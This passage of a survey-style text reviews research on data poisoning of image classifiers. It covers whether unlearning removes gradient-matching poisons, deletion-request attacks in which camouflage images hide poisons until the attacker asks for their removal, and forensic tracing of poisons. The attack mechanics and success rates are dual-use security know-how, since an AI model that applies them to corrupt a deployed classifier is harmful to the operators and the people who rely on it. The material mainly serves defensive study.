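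Pawelczyk and colleagues chose 100 targets at random, and the attack failed in 71.2% of cases, although their budget was larger than the 1% with which Geiping and colleagues reached about 90% success. They could study unlearning only on the remaining targets. These are the targets that matter to an operator, since a network that classifies the target correctly needs no repair, but there are few of them and most are probably easy targets.

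Continued training worked much better against poisons that lower overall accuracy than against those aimed at a single target. With 750 accuracy-lowering poisons, a network's accuracy was 81.7%. Ten more epochs on the remaining clean images raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Most of the mistakes these poisons cause also appear on the clean images, so further training can correct them. A mistake on a single target does not appear there, so a network can fit every clean image and still misclassify the target.

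The operator also needs a way to tell whether unlearning has worked. Researchers usually test this with membership inference, checking whether the network's loss on the deleted images is still suspiciously low. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared this with a more sensitive test. They added random noise ξ with standard deviation σ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image, and from it the score

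$$I = \frac{\langle g,\, \xi\rangle}{\sigma\,\|g\|}$$

If the network retains nothing of the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one test of noisy gradient descent, the mean was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after, so about two thirds of the shift remained. Most methods had looked successful under the usual test. Because the noise has to be in the images before training, this test can be used to evaluate unlearning methods, but an operator can't use it to check an existing network.

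### Why the effect persists

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that poisons move the weights further than ordinary images do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the unlearning budget allows. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-18, once with 384 poisons and once without them. Removing the poisons changed the classifier's weights much more than removing 384 random clean images did.

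The other explanation is that the poisons move the weights in a direction that does not affect the loss on the clean images. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss on the clean images is (θ₁ − 1)²/2, which does not depend on θ₂. If the poisons have moved θ₂ from 0 to 3, further training on the clean images leaves it at 3, because the gradient with respect to θ₂ is zero. Retraining from θ₂ = 0 would leave it at 0. Weight decay would shrink θ₂ only slowly, by about 2% in ten epochs with the settings that Pawelczyk and colleagues used for continued training, assuming mini-batches of 128 images.

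In an artificial regression problem, the gradients of the clean data were almost at right angles to the change needed to remove the poisons. But this test used poisons that lower overall accuracy, and on CIFAR-10, continued training repaired most of the damage from such poisons. That should not happen if the clean images carried no information about the damage. Both explanations are plausible for gradient matching, but the evidence comes from linear models, and only the test of distance included targeted poisons.

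### Other kinds of poison and incomplete lists

More recent tests of unlearning have mostly used attacks other than gradient matching. *MUBox* (2025) tests it against wrong labels and backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 or 5,000 poisons, all known to the operator. For wrong labels, a method that pushes many weights to zero gave the best balance between accuracy and removal. Overall, success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

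*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studied the more realistic case in which the operator has identified only some of the poisons. Even retraining can fail in this case, because the unidentified poisons remain in the training set and the network learns the same mistake again. Retraining removed 40.68% of the poisons' effect, SSD removed 83.41%, and an improved version of SSD removed 93.72%. The improved version also reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

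These poisons contained triggers, and SSD did not work against the poisons of Pawelczyk and colleagues even with a complete list. The results therefore do not contradict theirs. The problem of incomplete lists does apply to gradient matching. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 50 poisons were enough for 70% success on easy targets, so an operator who finds 450 of 500 poisons and retrains may still be vulnerable. (The attacker in those tests had optimised the 50 as a complete set, which may make them stronger than 50 leftovers from a larger one.)

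### Deletion requests that activate an attack

Unlearning can also activate a poisoning attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who adds both poisons and camouflages to the training set. The camouflages are altered images that cancel the poisons' effect, so the trained network classifies the target correctly. The attacker later asks the operator to delete the camouflages. Once they are unlearned, the poisons take effect and the network misclassifies the target.

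Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data deleted, and official guidance and precedents suggest that this right may extend to models trained on the data. Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that uses a classifier to block inappropriate pictures. An attacker who wants a compromising picture of a politician to pass as "safe" could wait until just before an election to request the deletion. In an ordinary poisoning attack, the mistake is present as soon as the network goes into service, and the attacker has little control over the timing.

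Cancelling poisons by adding images is easiest to see in a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose loss is −y·f(x) for a score f(x) and a label y. If the training set contains each poison a second time with the opposite label, the two losses add up to

$$-y\,f(x) + y\,f(x) = 0$$

for all weights, so training proceeds as if neither copy were there. An inspector would notice the wrong labels, however, and the cancellation is exact only for this loss. For neural networks, Di and colleagues used gradient matching a second time. The camouflages are correctly labelled pictures from the target's true class, with slight changes that make them teach the network the right answer for the target.

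Di and colleagues count camouflaging as successful if the network classifies the target correctly with both the poisons and the camouflages present. They calculate the camouflaging success rate only over cases in which the poisons alone had worked, so the success rate of the whole attack is the poisoning success rate multiplied by the camouflaging success rate. All the results below are for a perturbation bound of 16. Imagenette and Imagewoof are ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 900 images per class.

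| Dataset and model | Poisons work | Camouflages work | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in two classes, support vector machine | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Imagenette, VGG-16 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Imagewoof, ResNet-18 | 50% | 75% | 38% |

On the full CIFAR-10, with 0.6% poisons and 0.6% camouflages, camouflaging succeeded at least 70% of the time on four architectures, including ResNet-18, and about 30% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50. Each result comes from three to ten trials, so the differences between architectures may be due to chance. On the ImageNet subsets, poisons and camouflages together made up about 13% of the training data, and accuracy varied by up to 7%, which an operator might notice.

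Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because an attacker can try repeatedly in private and use an attempt that works. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one success. But each trial in their experiments had a different target, so the rates measure the share of targets on which the attack works. An attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified may find that it is a hard target, and repetition would then help much less.

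Exact retraining activates this attack, because it removes the camouflages completely. The attack also worked against one approximate method, which records the training steps and later reverses those that used the deleted images. A method that leaves most of the camouflages' effect in place should activate the attack less often. If camouflages are as hard to remove as the poisons were in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, some weak unlearning methods would protect the model by accident, but only because they fail to carry out the deletion request.

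Removing the poisons before the first training run would also stop the attack, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that the defences of Yang and colleagues might work here. *ReVeil* (2025) extends camouflaging to backdoors without needing access to the operator's model. The camouflages are meant to keep the backdoor inactive until the deletion request, so that the operator's tests for poisoning before deployment don't detect it. The attack in *Hard to Forget* instead aims to raise the operator's costs. Its poisons make an efficient unlearning system retrain from scratch far more often than normal.

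### Tracing a mistake back to training images

Both retraining and approximate unlearning require the operator to know which images are poisons. After a successful attack, the target and the wrong class the model assigned to it give the operator a clue that is unavailable to any defence before training.

Influence functions are an obvious way to use this clue. They estimate how much the loss on one image would change if the network had trained without another. With a for the adversarial gradient of the misclassified image, gᵢ for the gradient of training image i, and N for the number of training images, the estimate is

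$$\frac{1}{N}\,\big\langle a,\; H^{-1} g_i\big\rangle$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A high value means that the image contributed to the mistake. Without H, the value would be the inner product that gradient matching is designed to make positive, so the poisons should stand out. But the estimate uses the weights at the end of training, when the network fits most images well and their gradients are small, whereas the poisons acted over thousands of earlier steps. Each poison also contributes only a little.

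*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tried influence functions on an ordinary backdoor attack with a visible trigger and wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, precision (the share of flagged images that are poisons) and recall (the share of poisons that are flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also uses influence functions to find poisons for unlearning, and covers gradient matching and two attacks with wrong labels.

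Because poisons work as a group, Shan and colleagues search for groups of images. Starting with the whole training set, the investigator:

1. Computes for each image how the weights of the last layer would change if the network had to forget it, which here means giving every class the same probability.
2. Splits the images into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Trains a copy of the network to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on all other images.
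4. Drops the cluster as innocent if the copy's adversarial loss is no higher than that of the original network.

The investigator repeats this with the remaining images until no more clusters can be dropped. In a test with Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, this took 10.7 rounds on average. The adversarial loss was 0.61 originally, 0.39 after forgetting an innocent cluster and 8.81 after forgetting a cluster of poisons. These losses correspond to probabilities of 54%, 68% and 0.015% for the wrong class, so the two kinds of cluster are easy to tell apart.

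Shan and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each type of attack. The table gives its results for gradient matching, alongside those of two existing filters that they adapted for the purpose. The L2-norm filter looks for images with unusual features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, precision and recall | ImageNet, precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 99.7%, 96.8% | 99.1%, 97.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 49.3%, 53.9% | 53.5%, 47.2% |
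| L2-norm filter | 52.1%, 42.8% | 51.3%, 44.3% |

At these rates, tracing would find 484 of 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flag one or two clean images. Tracing took 21 minutes on CIFAR-10 and a little over three hours on ImageNet, where training a network takes much longer.

Recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4% as the attacker made larger perturbations, and Shan and colleagues infer that the missed poisons contributed little to the mistake. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' estimate that only 8% of gradient-matching poisons are effective. If that is right, a method that looks for contributions to the mistake should miss most of the others. However, the two studies computed gradients differently, and ineffective poisons may still form a recognisable cluster when the network has to forget them.

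The forgetting step is a form of approximate unlearning, and it apparently removes the mistake, which the eight methods on CIFAR-10 did not do reliably. It trains directly on the poisons, which Pawelczyk and colleagues consider necessary. However, the investigator only needs the adversarial loss to rise and can then discard the copy, while an operator would need the network to remain accurate. Testing the step with the same targets and computing budget as the other eight methods would show whether it is also useful for repair.

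The investigator must have the exact misclassified image and the class it received, the trained network, the training program and the complete training set. The luggage operator would therefore have to discover that a dangerous bag had passed and still have the scanner's picture of it. The method also requires that no more than half of the training set be poisoned. Tracing the poisons to a person or supplier further requires records of where each training image came from.

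Shan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the method and tried to evade it, for example by making poisons resemble clean images more closely in the space used for clustering. Across seven attack and dataset combinations, this lowered precision and recall by less than 3.6 points and made the attacks much less successful. Precision and recall stayed above 97% when gradient-matching poisons were split into two separate groups.

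In federated learning, the central server cannot apply this method because it does not have the training images. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to trace a misclassified input to the participants who caused the mistake.
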